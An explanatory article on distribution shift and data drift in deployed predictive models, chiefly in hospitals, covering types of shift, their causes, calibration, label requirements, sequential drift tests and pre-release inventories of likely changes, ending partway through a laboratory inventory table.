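# Distribution shift and data drift in deployed AI: how the causes are foreseen and the loss of accuracy is detected

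## How data can change between training and use

A predictive model is a program that turns inputs into an estimate of something not yet known. It may estimate the probability that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from their temperature, pulse and blood results, or the probability that an email is spam from the words in it. Developers train the model on past cases whose outcomes they know, and a hospital, bank or mail service then runs it on new ones. This works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that matter for the prediction. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. Data drift is a distribution shift that develops over time at a place where the model is already running.

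In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a widely used sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, because of spurious alarms. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter co-written by the chair of the committee that withdrew the alert, reports that Covid-19 had changed the make-up of the hospital's patients, and with it the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. The letter calls this an extreme case of dataset shift, and many shifts are harder to notice.

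Statisticians, computer scientists and medical researchers use the terms "dataset shift", "domain shift", "data shift" and "distribution shift" to mean mostly the same thing, as Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) note in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. A model learns from the joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of the two: the share of all emails, say, that contain the word "invoice" and are spam. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) starts its definitions from the two equivalent ways of splitting this distribution into factors:

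P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is the frequency of each kind of input, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given the input. P(Y) is the frequency of each outcome, called prevalence in medicine, and P(X|Y) is the frequency of each kind of input among cases with the same outcome. A predictive model estimates P(Y|X).

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The model receives a different mix of inputs, but each input still has the same correct answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a model that developers train on elderly patients and a clinic uses on younger ones, while the diagnostic logic stays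 the same.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. Some outcomes become rarer or more common, but the inputs that go with each outcome look the same as before. For example, developers may train an image classifier on a thousand pictures of each of a thousand kinds of object, then release it to people who photograph some kinds far more often than others. An outbreak can cause the same kind of shift for a model of an infectious disease by making the disease common.

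Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, so that the same input calls for a different prediction. The usual name for a soft drink varies across the United States, so a translation program that is right in one region can be wrong in another. A revised medical guideline can lead doctors to diagnose the same findings differently. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) cites a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, after which the same loan application may carry a different risk.

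Each definition specifies what happens to some of the factors, but *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* notes that the literature often doesn't address the others. Some of these can be worked out from probability theory. If a disease becomes twice as common and its symptoms stay the same, a patient with a given set of symptoms is now more likely to have it, so label shift also changes P(Y|X). The term concept shift is therefore best kept for cases where P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) both change, since a change in prevalence alone cannot explain them.

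The kind of shift to expect depends partly on the direction of cause and effect. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift when the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. For medical images, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. A radiologist's outline of a tumour on a scan would have been different, so the image causes that label, but a laboratory's biopsy result would have stayed the same. Experts who try to list likely changes before release extend this reasoning to many variables with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from cause to effect.

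Cases in which only one part of P(X,Y) changes are unusual. Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare several parts change together more often than not. At Michigan, the mix of patients and what a fever indicated changed at the same time. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate cancer model trained on research scans, mostly of younger men, from a high-resolution 3-tesla magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner. Clinics then use the model on patients of other ages, scanned with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. Because image quality and age change together, the model may mistake image quality for a sign of cancer.

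A factor missing from the data can have the same effect. Suppose a hospital's records omit smoking, and the hospital begins to serve an area with more smokers. Coughs become more frequent, which is a change in P(X), and any given cough is more likely to indicate serious disease, which is a change in P(Y|X). To cover such cases, *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the requirement of a fixed P(Y|X) from the definition of covariate shift. The broader definition is probably closer to what happens in hospitals. The narrower one is still useful because it identifies the situation in which the old relation remains valid and developers can correct for the new mix of inputs by weighting some training cases more than others.

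### Where the changes come from

Classifying a shift statistically does not always lead to the right fix. Butler and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a sepsis model that works at one hospital and fails at another. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently and reweight the data, but this helps little. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the fix is to calibrate the measurements. For this reason, they also group shifts by origin, under three headings: the population; exposure, selection and observation; and definitions. They acknowledge that the headings overlap and are incomplete.

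Population changes are changes in who the patients are and how ill they are. A model built on hospital admissions may give wrong probabilities in a general practice, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease and have not yet been referred by another doctor. An urban hospital's patient population also changes when it buys rural practices.

The second heading covers the steps that turn a patient into a row of data, beginning with selection. Dive into Deep Learning gives a first-hand account of a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and diet. The textbook classifies this as covariate shift, which seems too mild because P(Y|X) was wrong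 too. In the company's samples, the older men were the ill ones, which would not be true among the men who eventually took the test.

Data can also change because of how it is measured. A new scanner, or a software update to an old one, can change how the same body looks in an image. A model trained on body mass index measured by nurses may have to run on weights and heights that patients report themselves. Older tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were positive almost only after a heart attack, but newer high-sensitivity tests can be positive in a variety of conditions. Working practices also affect the record. A study by Agniel and colleagues, which appears in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result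 did. If a hospital starts to order such a test routinely for everybody, its patients' risk scores could rise without any change in their health.

A label's meaning can change when the definition behind it is revised. Under the Sepsis-2 criteria, doctors identified sepsis mainly by signs of inflammation. The Sepsis-3 criteria of 2016 are based on failing organs instead and pick out a different group of patients. Hospitals recorded Covid-19 as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress until April 2020, when it received its own diagnosis code. A new coding system can also change how often a condition appears in the data. When American insurers moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, the prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed by more than 20% in claims from more than 18 million adults.

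A change in payment rules can alter how a diagnosis is recorded, and this can look like label shift if only P(Y) is checked. After the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the reported death rate among these patients fell. The timing and the lower death rate suggest that hospitals had begun to give the diagnosis to milder cases, not that sepsis had become more common. If so, the inputs for patients labeled with sepsis would also have changed, and a correction for prevalence alone would miss that.

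Using a model can also change the data it receives. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and those in trainers default. Once the lender acts on this, customers notice and all start wearing Oxfords, but they are no more likely to repay than before.

Data can change slowly or quickly, and for different reasons. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, contrasts the slow rise of life expectancy with the rapid fall in deaths from an infection after a vaccination campaign. Under these recommendations, people who document a dataset should describe any such change they know of or expect.

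### Measures of accuracy

Whether a shift has done harm depends on the measure used. Most models produce a score or probability, and users choose the threshold above which it counts as an alert. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who do not. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is what staff experience day to day.

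Take a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and run it on 1,000 people at two different prevalences.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
| People without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 0.47 | 16/114 = 0.14 |

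The model has not changed, and neither has its ability to recognise the condition. Yet staff who used to deal with about one false alert for every correct one now deal with six. In general, positive predictive value equals

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Sensitivity and specificity stay the same in this example because they depend only on P(X|Y), which label shift does not change. The example is idealised, however. If a condition becomes rarer because patients now seek care earlier in its course, the cases may also be milder and harder to detect, and sensitivity would fall along with prevalence.

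The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold or on prevalence. Some other measures do depend on prevalence. For example, the area under the precision-recall curve equals the prevalence when a model has no predictive ability, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions*.

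The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the patients it gives a risk of 0.8 will have the event. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, which concerns hospital readmission, describes the standard check. Analysts sort patients by predicted probability, divide them into ten equal groups, and plot each group's average prediction against the share of its patients who were readmitted. If calibration is good, the ten points lie near the diagonal.

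Two numbers summarise such a plot. Analysts fit the equation

logit(true probability) = α + β × logit(predicted probability),

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The calibration intercept α is ideally 0 and the calibration slope β ideally 1. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the reading: an intercept below 0 means that the model overstates risk on average, and one above 0 that it understates it. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too low for people at low risk and too high for people at high risk. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.7, for instance, predictions of 2% and 90% correspond to real risks of about 6% and 82%.

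Label shift changes these numbers in a recognisable way. Guan and colleagues describe a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which then underpredicts risk in a hospital where 20% do. If the model was perfectly calibrated at first and sepsis looks the same in both hospitals, Bayes' rule multiplies every patient's odds by the ratio of the two hospitals' overall odds, (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.10/0.90) = 2.25. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.10 then has a true risk of 0.20, and one with a predicted risk of 0.50 has a true risk of 0.69. Multiplying the odds by 2.25 adds 0.81 on the logit scale, so the intercept is 0.81, the slope stays at 1, and the AUROC does not change.

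Real results can come close to this pattern. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* evaluates, in a Taiwanese city, a score that estimates the chance that the heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The intercept was +0.71 and the slope was 0.90, with a confidence interval for the slope (0.62 to 1.18) that includes the ideal value of 1. The score still ranked patients well, but its probabilities were too low. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's output probabilities without refitting the model, can easily correct this kind of error, but it cannot restore a ranking that a concept shift has scrambled.

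### Three occasions for checking a model

Developers usually check a model before release by testing it on data held back from training. This data comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same peculiarities. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture. Developers can go further by asking people who know the setting what is likely to change, and by using external validation, which tests the finished model on data from a place that supplied none of its training data.

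Data can also change when a model is moved to a new site. Finlayson and colleagues advise hospitals to compare their input devices with those the model was built for, and to run the model for a time with its output hidden from clinicians. Testing a model on data from the site that will use it is called local validation.

Checks must continue for as long as the model is in use, since data drift can begin at any time. Guan and colleagues set out the basic rule, which is to fix a margin in advance and treat the model as degraded once its accuracy on recent cases falls more than that margin below its accuracy at validation. This requires known outcomes, which can take a long time to arrive. For example, the accuracy of a model that predicts death within a year can't be fully measured until a year after its predictions. During this label delay, a hospital can only compare recent inputs and predictions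 with older ones, using statistical tests called drift detectors.

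## What theory says about when a change does harm and can be detected

A drift detector can show that recent data differ from older data, but not whether the model now makes more mistakes. That depends on which inputs became more common and how well the model handles them.

### How a shift raises the average error

A model's average error is a weighted sum: the error rate on each kind of input, multiplied by how often that input occurs. It can rise because hard inputs become more common, or because the model does worse on inputs of the same kind. Write p0(x) for the frequency of input x before a change and e0(x) for the model's error rate on it, and p1(x) and e1(x) for the same quantities afterwards. Then

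change in average error = Σ [p1(x) − p0(x)] × e0(x) + Σ p1(x) × [e1(x) − e0(x)].

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from this split. The sum on the left, here called the mix term, is the effect of a change in P(X), and the sum on the right, the error-rate term, is the effect of a change in P(Y|X).

A model might be wrong for 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones. Suppose the clinic using it starts to see more old patients, and the model then becomes less accurate for them.

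| | Share of old patients | Error, young | Error, old | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| After the mix changes | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| After the error rate changes too | 50% | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |

The mix term is 0.30 × 20 − 0.30 × 5 = 4.5 percentage points, and the error-rate term is 0.50 × 10 = 5 points. They add up to the whole rise of 9.5 points.

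But the split depends on which change is applied first. If the error rate is changed first, while old patients are still 20% of the total, it accounts for only 2 points and the mix for 7.5. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) averages over both orders with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, which here gives 6 points to the mix and 3.5 to the error rate. So a claim that covariate shift caused 47% of a loss, or 79% of it, means little unless the analyst says how the loss was divided.

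The formula also shows why the size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm. If the model above had an error rate of 8% in both age groups, the share of old patients could go from 20% to 90% without changing the average error. But if the model is wrong about every image from one rare type of scanner and about 8% of the rest, and that scanner's share of images goes from 1% to 6%, the average error rises by 0.05 × 92 = 4.6 points. This is slightly more than the increase caused by the 30-point change in the age mix.

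Harm also depends on the model. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) gives an example in which the same shift had opposite effects on two classifiers that learned from different views of the same data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a harmless label shift in which positives fall from 70% to 30% of cases, but the classes are so far apart that the model still separates them. They argue that an alarm should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, and that the distinction between covariate and label shift matters much less for this purpose. They define harm as a rise in expected loss beyond a tolerance that the user fixes in advance.

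The user must also choose the right loss. In the previous section's example, a fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% left staff with about six false alerts for every correct one. Because the model is more accurate on healthy people, the same fall lowered its average error from 11% to 10.2%, which a monitor of average error would record as a slight improvement.

An average can hide a serious loss of accuracy in one group of patients. Singh and colleagues built a procedure, SHIFT, to look for such groups. A domain expert sets the smallest group and the smallest drop in accuracy that matter. The procedure searches one part of the data for a group with a larger drop, tests on the remaining data whether the drop is real, then looks for a few variables that could explain it. The researchers applied it to a readmission model trained at an academic hospital and moved to a safety-net hospital, which serves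 many poor and uninsured patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The leading explanation for both terms was the number of emergency department visits, which led the researchers to find that the two hospitals' data had been extracted differently. Once they corrected this, the mix term no longer produced a significant drop in any group. This example covers only one pair of hospitals.

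The split can't be calculated for new kinds of input, because the model has no old error rate on them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare old and new error only on inputs that are reasonably common in both datasets. To find these inputs, they train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and give most weight to the cases it can't classify confidently. A separate term covers inputs that are common only in the new data. In their example, a model that predicts employment from census data is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict, developers can reweight the old training data. If people of the same description are employed at different rates in the two states, developers need new labels or additional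 inputs. If Maryland has kinds of people whom West Virginia lacks, developers need to survey those people.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

All of these calculations use outcomes. Without outcomes, a monitor can miss even a very harmful change, as a small example proves.

Suppose a model diagnoses a disease in every patient with a raised value on a blood test, and half of all patients have a raised value. In world A, 90% of patients with a raised value have the disease, as do 10% of the others, so the model is right 90% of the time. In world B, the disease has been redefined. Half of all patients still have a raised value, but only 40% of those now count as ill, along with 10% of the others. The model's accuracy is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%.

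Someone who sees only the blood tests receives the same stream of data in both worlds, so any alarm they design has the same probability of going off in both. If they set it to give a false alarm 5% of the time in world A, it will detect the loss of accuracy in world B only 5% of the time. Data from a million more patients would not help, and neither would tracking the model's predictions, confidence or internal activations, since the model computes all of these from the inputs.

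*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, if the classifier can be of any kind, its accuracy on new data can be worked out only when the old labelled data, the new inputs and some assumption about the shift together determine the new P(Y|X). So no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works for every kind of shift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) acknowledges the same limit, since without labels its method can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome only if the inputs also change. The inputs often do change, and this may set off an input-based alarm, but the alarm doesn't show whether accuracy fell or by how much.

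Analysts can estimate the new average error without new labels if they assume covariate shift, under which the earlier error rates still apply. They use importance weighting, which weights each earlier labelled case by p1(x)/p0(x), the ratio of its new frequency to its earlier one. In the clinic example, young patients get a weight of 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and old patients 0.50/0.20 = 2.5. The weighted error is 0.80 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.20 × 2.5 × 20% = 12.5%, which is correct. But if the error rate among old patients then rises to 30%, the estimate stays at 12.5% while the true figure is 17.5%.

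Importance weighting also fails when the new inputs never occurred before, because p0(x) is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the method's statistical guarantees typically become uninformative then. The estimate is already unreliable when such inputs were rare. If only 10 of 1,000 earlier labelled cases were elderly patients, and half of the new patients are elderly, each of those 10 cases gets a weight of 50, and together they carry half of the total weight.

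The same restriction applies to stress tests before release. The method in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) lets a user specify what may change, such as how often doctors order a test, and what must stay fixed, such as the patients' ages and histories. It then finds the subset of existing cases, of a chosen size, that meets these conditions and has the worst average loss. A developer can therefore learn which changes would be dangerous without having to collect new data. But Subbaswamy and colleagues note that data from an emergency department can't reveal how a model would do in intensive care, where different things happen to patients.

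Under label shift, prevalence can be estimated from the rate of alerts when outcomes are missing. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the share of patients who trigger an alert is 0.10 + 0.70 × prevalence. If alerts fall from 17% of patients to 11.4%, prevalence must have fallen from 10% to 2%, provided that sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. If either has changed, this conclusion can be badly wrong. Alerts would also fall to 11.4% if prevalence were still 10% and sensitivity had dropped to 0.24. A hospital could then believe that fewer patients had the condition when the model was in fact missing about three-quarters of the cases.

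### How many labels a test needs

The number of labelled cases needed to notice a given fall in accuracy follows from the binomial distribution, which describes repeated yes-or-no results. Say that a model's accuracy was 0.90 at validation and that its owner wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.85, using a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate. The usual normal approximation gives

n = [1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)]² ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 315.

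The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% false alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. A hospital may be able to collect 315 labels in a week, but if the measure is sensitivity, only patients who have the condition count. If 5% of patients have it, the hospital needs about 6,300 patients with known outcomes to get 315 positive cases. At 50 patients a day, that takes about four months, plus the label delay.

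The calculation is optimistic, partly because it treats the old accuracy of 0.90 as known exactly. If that figure also comes from a sample, the test needs about 686 cases from each period, or about 13,700 patients per period for sensitivity. Smaller losses take far more cases to detect. A fall to 0.875 needs about 1,200 cases, nearly four times as many as a fall to 0.85. If the owner accepts a loss of 3 points and wants an alarm only for larger losses, the test has to distinguish 0.85 from 0.87, which takes about 2,300 cases.

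Detecting harm to a subgroup also requires a sample from that subgroup. Singh and colleagues simulated a change in P(Y|X) that affected only people with extreme values of one variable. With 8,000 labelled cases from each of two settings, the SHIFT test detected the harm in 56% of the simulated datasets, while two general-purpose tests detected it in 26% and 6%.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

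A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. A hospital that tests its model every month on fresh cases takes that risk twelve times a year. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. If the hospital instead re-analyses all the data collected so far each month, the chance grows more slowly because successive results are similar, but it still approaches certainty if testing continues for ever.

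The simplest correction divides the 5% among the planned tests. With twelve tests, each gets about 0.4%, and detecting the fall from 0.90 to 0.85 takes roughly 540 labelled cases instead of 315. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such a correction ignores the overlap between successive tests and so becomes too conservative. They propose a sequential test, which remains valid no matter how often someone checks the result.

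The procedure uses labelled validation data to compute an upper bound on the model's old expected loss. As new labels arrive, it computes a lower bound on the new expected loss that is very likely to be correct at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the new lower bound exceeds the old upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The loss must lie within known limits, as it does when each prediction is scored as right or wrong. The new cases must be independent of one another, but their distribution may keep changing, and labels may arrive late and in batches.

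This protection reduces sensitivity. With 1,000 validation cases, the simplest formula for the upper bound, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln 40 ÷ 2,000), or 4.3 percentage points, to the measured error, and any tolerance is added on top of that. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that account for how much the losses vary, which can be much tighter.

When the new distribution is allowed to change, the test tracks the running risk, the average expected loss over all cases since monitoring began. A long period of good performance can therefore hide a recent failure. Suppose a model has an error rate of 8% on its first 1,000 cases and 20% on all later cases, and the test tolerates a rise of 5 points, to 13%. The true running risk passes 13% only after another 715 cases, and the test can't be expected to respond before that.

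To catch a sudden change sooner, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This gives up the guarantee that a false alarm will probably never happen, so designers judge such a scheme by the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a scheme of this general type, the expected delay is shorter when the change raises the model's loss more.

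### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Sequential tests solve the problem of repeated looks at the data, but they still need labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to make better use of a small number of true labels. The method gives unlabelled cases synthetic labels, which are guesses by another model or by the monitored model itself, and uses the true labels to correct for errors in those guesses.

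At each time step, the monitor receives a few labelled cases and a larger number of unlabelled ones. It computes the model's error on the unlabelled cases as though the synthetic labels were true. It then measures the error on the labelled cases against both kinds of label, subtracts the synthetic-label error from the true-label error, and adds the difference to the first figure. For example, suppose the error rate measured against synthetic labels is 12% on the unlabelled cases and 11% on the labelled ones, while the true labels give 15% on the labelled cases. The synthetic labels understate the error by 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 4% = 16%. On average this estimate equals the true error, even if the synthetic labels are poor.

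A weight, η, controls how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels. It multiplies both synthetic error rates, so with η = 0 the estimate uses only true labels. Zhang and colleagues set η from earlier time steps, making it larger when synthetic and true losses have tended to rise and fall together. The weight must not depend on the current data, because that could bias the estimate. The remaining steps follow Podkopaev and Ramdas. The monitor averages its estimates over time, computes a lower bound that is valid at all times, and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the upper bound on the old loss plus the tolerance.

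The same guarantee holds, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the user chooses, whatever form the shift takes and however bad the synthetic labels are. Zhang and colleagues call it assumption-free, which is a slight overstatement, because the loss must be bounded, at least one true label must arrive at every step, and the labelled and unlabelled cases must be random samples from the same distribution. Monitors that use no true labels have to assume more, for instance that the model's confidence is well calibrated, which is hard to check.

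In both experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and the permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%. One experiment added increasing noise to a classifier's input images. The other gave a small language model harder questions from step 200 onward.

| | True running risk passes the limit | Prediction-powered alarm | Alarm from true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
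| Noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

A monitor that used only unlabelled data raised no alarm about the images during the experiment. Prediction-powered monitoring raised its alarm 30 to 40 steps earlier than the method that ignored unlabelled cases, and so needed 30 to 40 fewer true labels. The gain is modest, since about 220 steps still passed between the harm and the alarm in the language model experiment.

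Better synthetic labels led to earlier alarms. With η fixed at 1, the average alarm for the language model came at step 528 when a small model supplied the labels and at step 461 when GPT-4.1 did. Setting η from past data brought these forward to 509 and 450. But with η = 1, a single estimate can range from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, and the lower bound has to allow for this wider range. Unless the synthetic labels are informative enough to make up for that, the alarm comes later than it would with true labels alone. All of these shifts were artificial, so the results are better evidence for the mathematics than for the savings to expect in a hospital.

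### The case for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to use tests of this general kind routinely. Their position paper covers predictive models but not generative ones. They describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and argue that by the time clinicians notice a model has become worse, it may already have harmed patients. They call a method statistically valid if it has explicit guarantees on its error rates and supports formal inference under assumptions stated in advance.

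Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals monitor a model in two stages. The hospital first tests whether the data have changed since the model's release. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount, or below a fixed minimum, and then looks for the patients most affected. Dolin and colleagues prefer this to models that update continually, which need frequent labels and leave auditors with no fixed version to examine. They also consider Bayesian change-point detection, which depends on prior probabilities that hospitals rarely have, and conformal methods, which assume that the order of the cases carries no information.

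There is a strong argument for fixing thresholds and error rates beforehand, because a hospital that decides after seeing the data whether a fall in performance is serious can explain away almost any result. The order of the two stages is harder to defend. In a large hospital, a test for any difference between old and new inputs will nearly always find one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of those the paper lists, compares the cumulative distributions of a single variable. With 500 patients in each period, a gap must reach 8.6 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, but with 100,000 in each, 0.6 points is enough, and a gap that small may well be harmless. Input tests also miss a pure concept shift, as the two worlds showed. The paper's test for concept shift uses labels, but a hospital that has those labels could test performance directly.

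A sequential test remains valid when labels are delayed, but its alarms then concern past patients, not current ones. Labels may also arrive in an unrepresentative order. If a model predicts death within a year, for example, a death is known on the day it happens, but survival is known only when the year is over. A hospital that analyses outcomes as they come in will therefore overestimate the death rate. It has to wait until follow-up is complete for everyone in a batch. Some labels never arrive, as *STUDD* (2021) points out.

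Dolin and colleagues list the scarcity of labels among the open problems. They suggest surrogate labels, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90, but warn that surrogates can be noisy and get worse over time. This is a serious difficulty for their case, because a change in billing practice could set off an alarm about a model that works as well as before, or hide a real decline.

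Biased labels are a deeper problem, since guarantees on error rates cover only chance variation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, the model catches 80 of them, and doctors look for the disease only in patients who trigger an alert. The records then contain only the 80 cases the model caught, so its measured sensitivity is 100%. If it later catches only 50, the records contain 50 cases and measured sensitivity is still 100%. No test on these records can detect the decline, and more records would only make the wrong figure look more precise. Prediction-powered monitoring has the same problem, because it corrects synthetic labels towards the recorded ones. A model's alerts can also distort the labels by leading to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome.

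The hospital can address this problem by checking a random sample of the patients whom the model did not flag. In this example, with a specificity of 0.90, the share of unflagged patients who have the disease rises from 2.4% to 5.8% when sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50. By the same formula as before, thorough checks on about 210 unflagged patients would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A higher prevalence could cause a similar rise, so the hospital would also have to look at the number of confirmed cases among flagged patients. That number would go up if the disease had become more common and down if the model was missing more cases.

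## How experts list likely changes before release

Tests on outcomes detect harm only after a model has made mistakes on real cases, so before release developers rely on domain experts to foresee changes. These are people who know the setting that produces the data, such as nurses, radiographers and laboratory managers. A laboratory manager may know that the hospital will replace a blood analyser next spring, which no analysis of past data could reveal. Developers can record this knowledge in an inventory of things that may vary, or in a causal diagram, which also shows how each change would affect the model's inputs and the outcome it predicts.

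### The FUTURE-AI guideline

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a guideline published in the BMJ, is the best-known call for an inventory in medicine. It has 30 recommendations on how to build, test and run medical AI. At the design stage, the team should state where people will use the tool, such as hospitals, general practices or patients' homes, and anticipate differences in users, equipment, clinical definitions and computer systems. The team should also list the sources of variation that might affect the tool in the real world, then choose training data that cover them and test the tool against them. The guideline highly recommends all of these steps, even for research prototypes.

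In the preprint of the guideline, Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023) break the inventory into smaller steps. The team consults clinicians, technicians, data and IT managers, and device vendors. It asks them about equipment, such as differences in calibration, and about protocols, such as how staff acquire and annotate images. It also asks about operators, who differ in experience and get tired, and about artefacts, such as blur from a patient's movement. Finally, it asks about context, because data from an emergency unit or a very busy day may be of lower quality.

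These headings mostly describe how sites and staff differ at a given moment. To foresee data drift, the team also has to ask what will change and when. The guideline's recommendations on risk management and auditing cover part of this. They include a file that rates the likelihood of each risk, and periodic audits for drift, for example every year. Adding an expected date to each line of the inventory would be simpler.

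The guideline came out of a two-year modified Delphi process, in which experts comment and vote in several rounds while the organisers revise the text. Six groups of three experts drafted 55 recommendations for medical imaging. The organisers cut these to 22 based on a survey of 72 experts, then expanded the list to 30 when they widened the scope to all of healthcare. Another 44 experts then commented, and four online meetings dealt with the remaining disputes. In the final vote, all 30 recommendations passed with less than 5% disagreement among 117 experts from 50 countries.

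This shows that a wide range of specialists consider the advice sensible. It does not show that models lose less accuracy when their developers follow it, which would require comparing teams that made an inventory with teams that did not. Many of the voters had also helped to shape the text. The organisers dropped recommendations that drew heavy criticism, mostly those that prescribed specific methods, which may be why the guideline gives no test of whether an inventory is complete. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for research on images of the teeth and jaws, advises readers to treat FUTURE-AI mainly as guidance, because evidence from prospective use in that field is limited.

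### An inventory for a hospital laboratory

A hypothetical model estimates a patient's risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from age and routine blood tests. One test measures creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. An inventory of likely changes at the laboratory might look like this.

| Source of change | Who would know | Signal in the data |
|---|---|---|
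| New reagent lot (a batch of the chemicals for a test) | Biochemist in charge of quality control | Results of one test jump on the day the lot changes |
| Replacement analyser | Laboratory manager, supplier | Several tests shift together, but only in samples run on the new machine |
| Creatinine reported in µmol/L instead of mg/dL | Laboratory IT manager | Every value becomes about 88 times as large |
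| New code for a test | Laboratory IT manager | The model stops receiving results, though the laboratory does as many tests as before |
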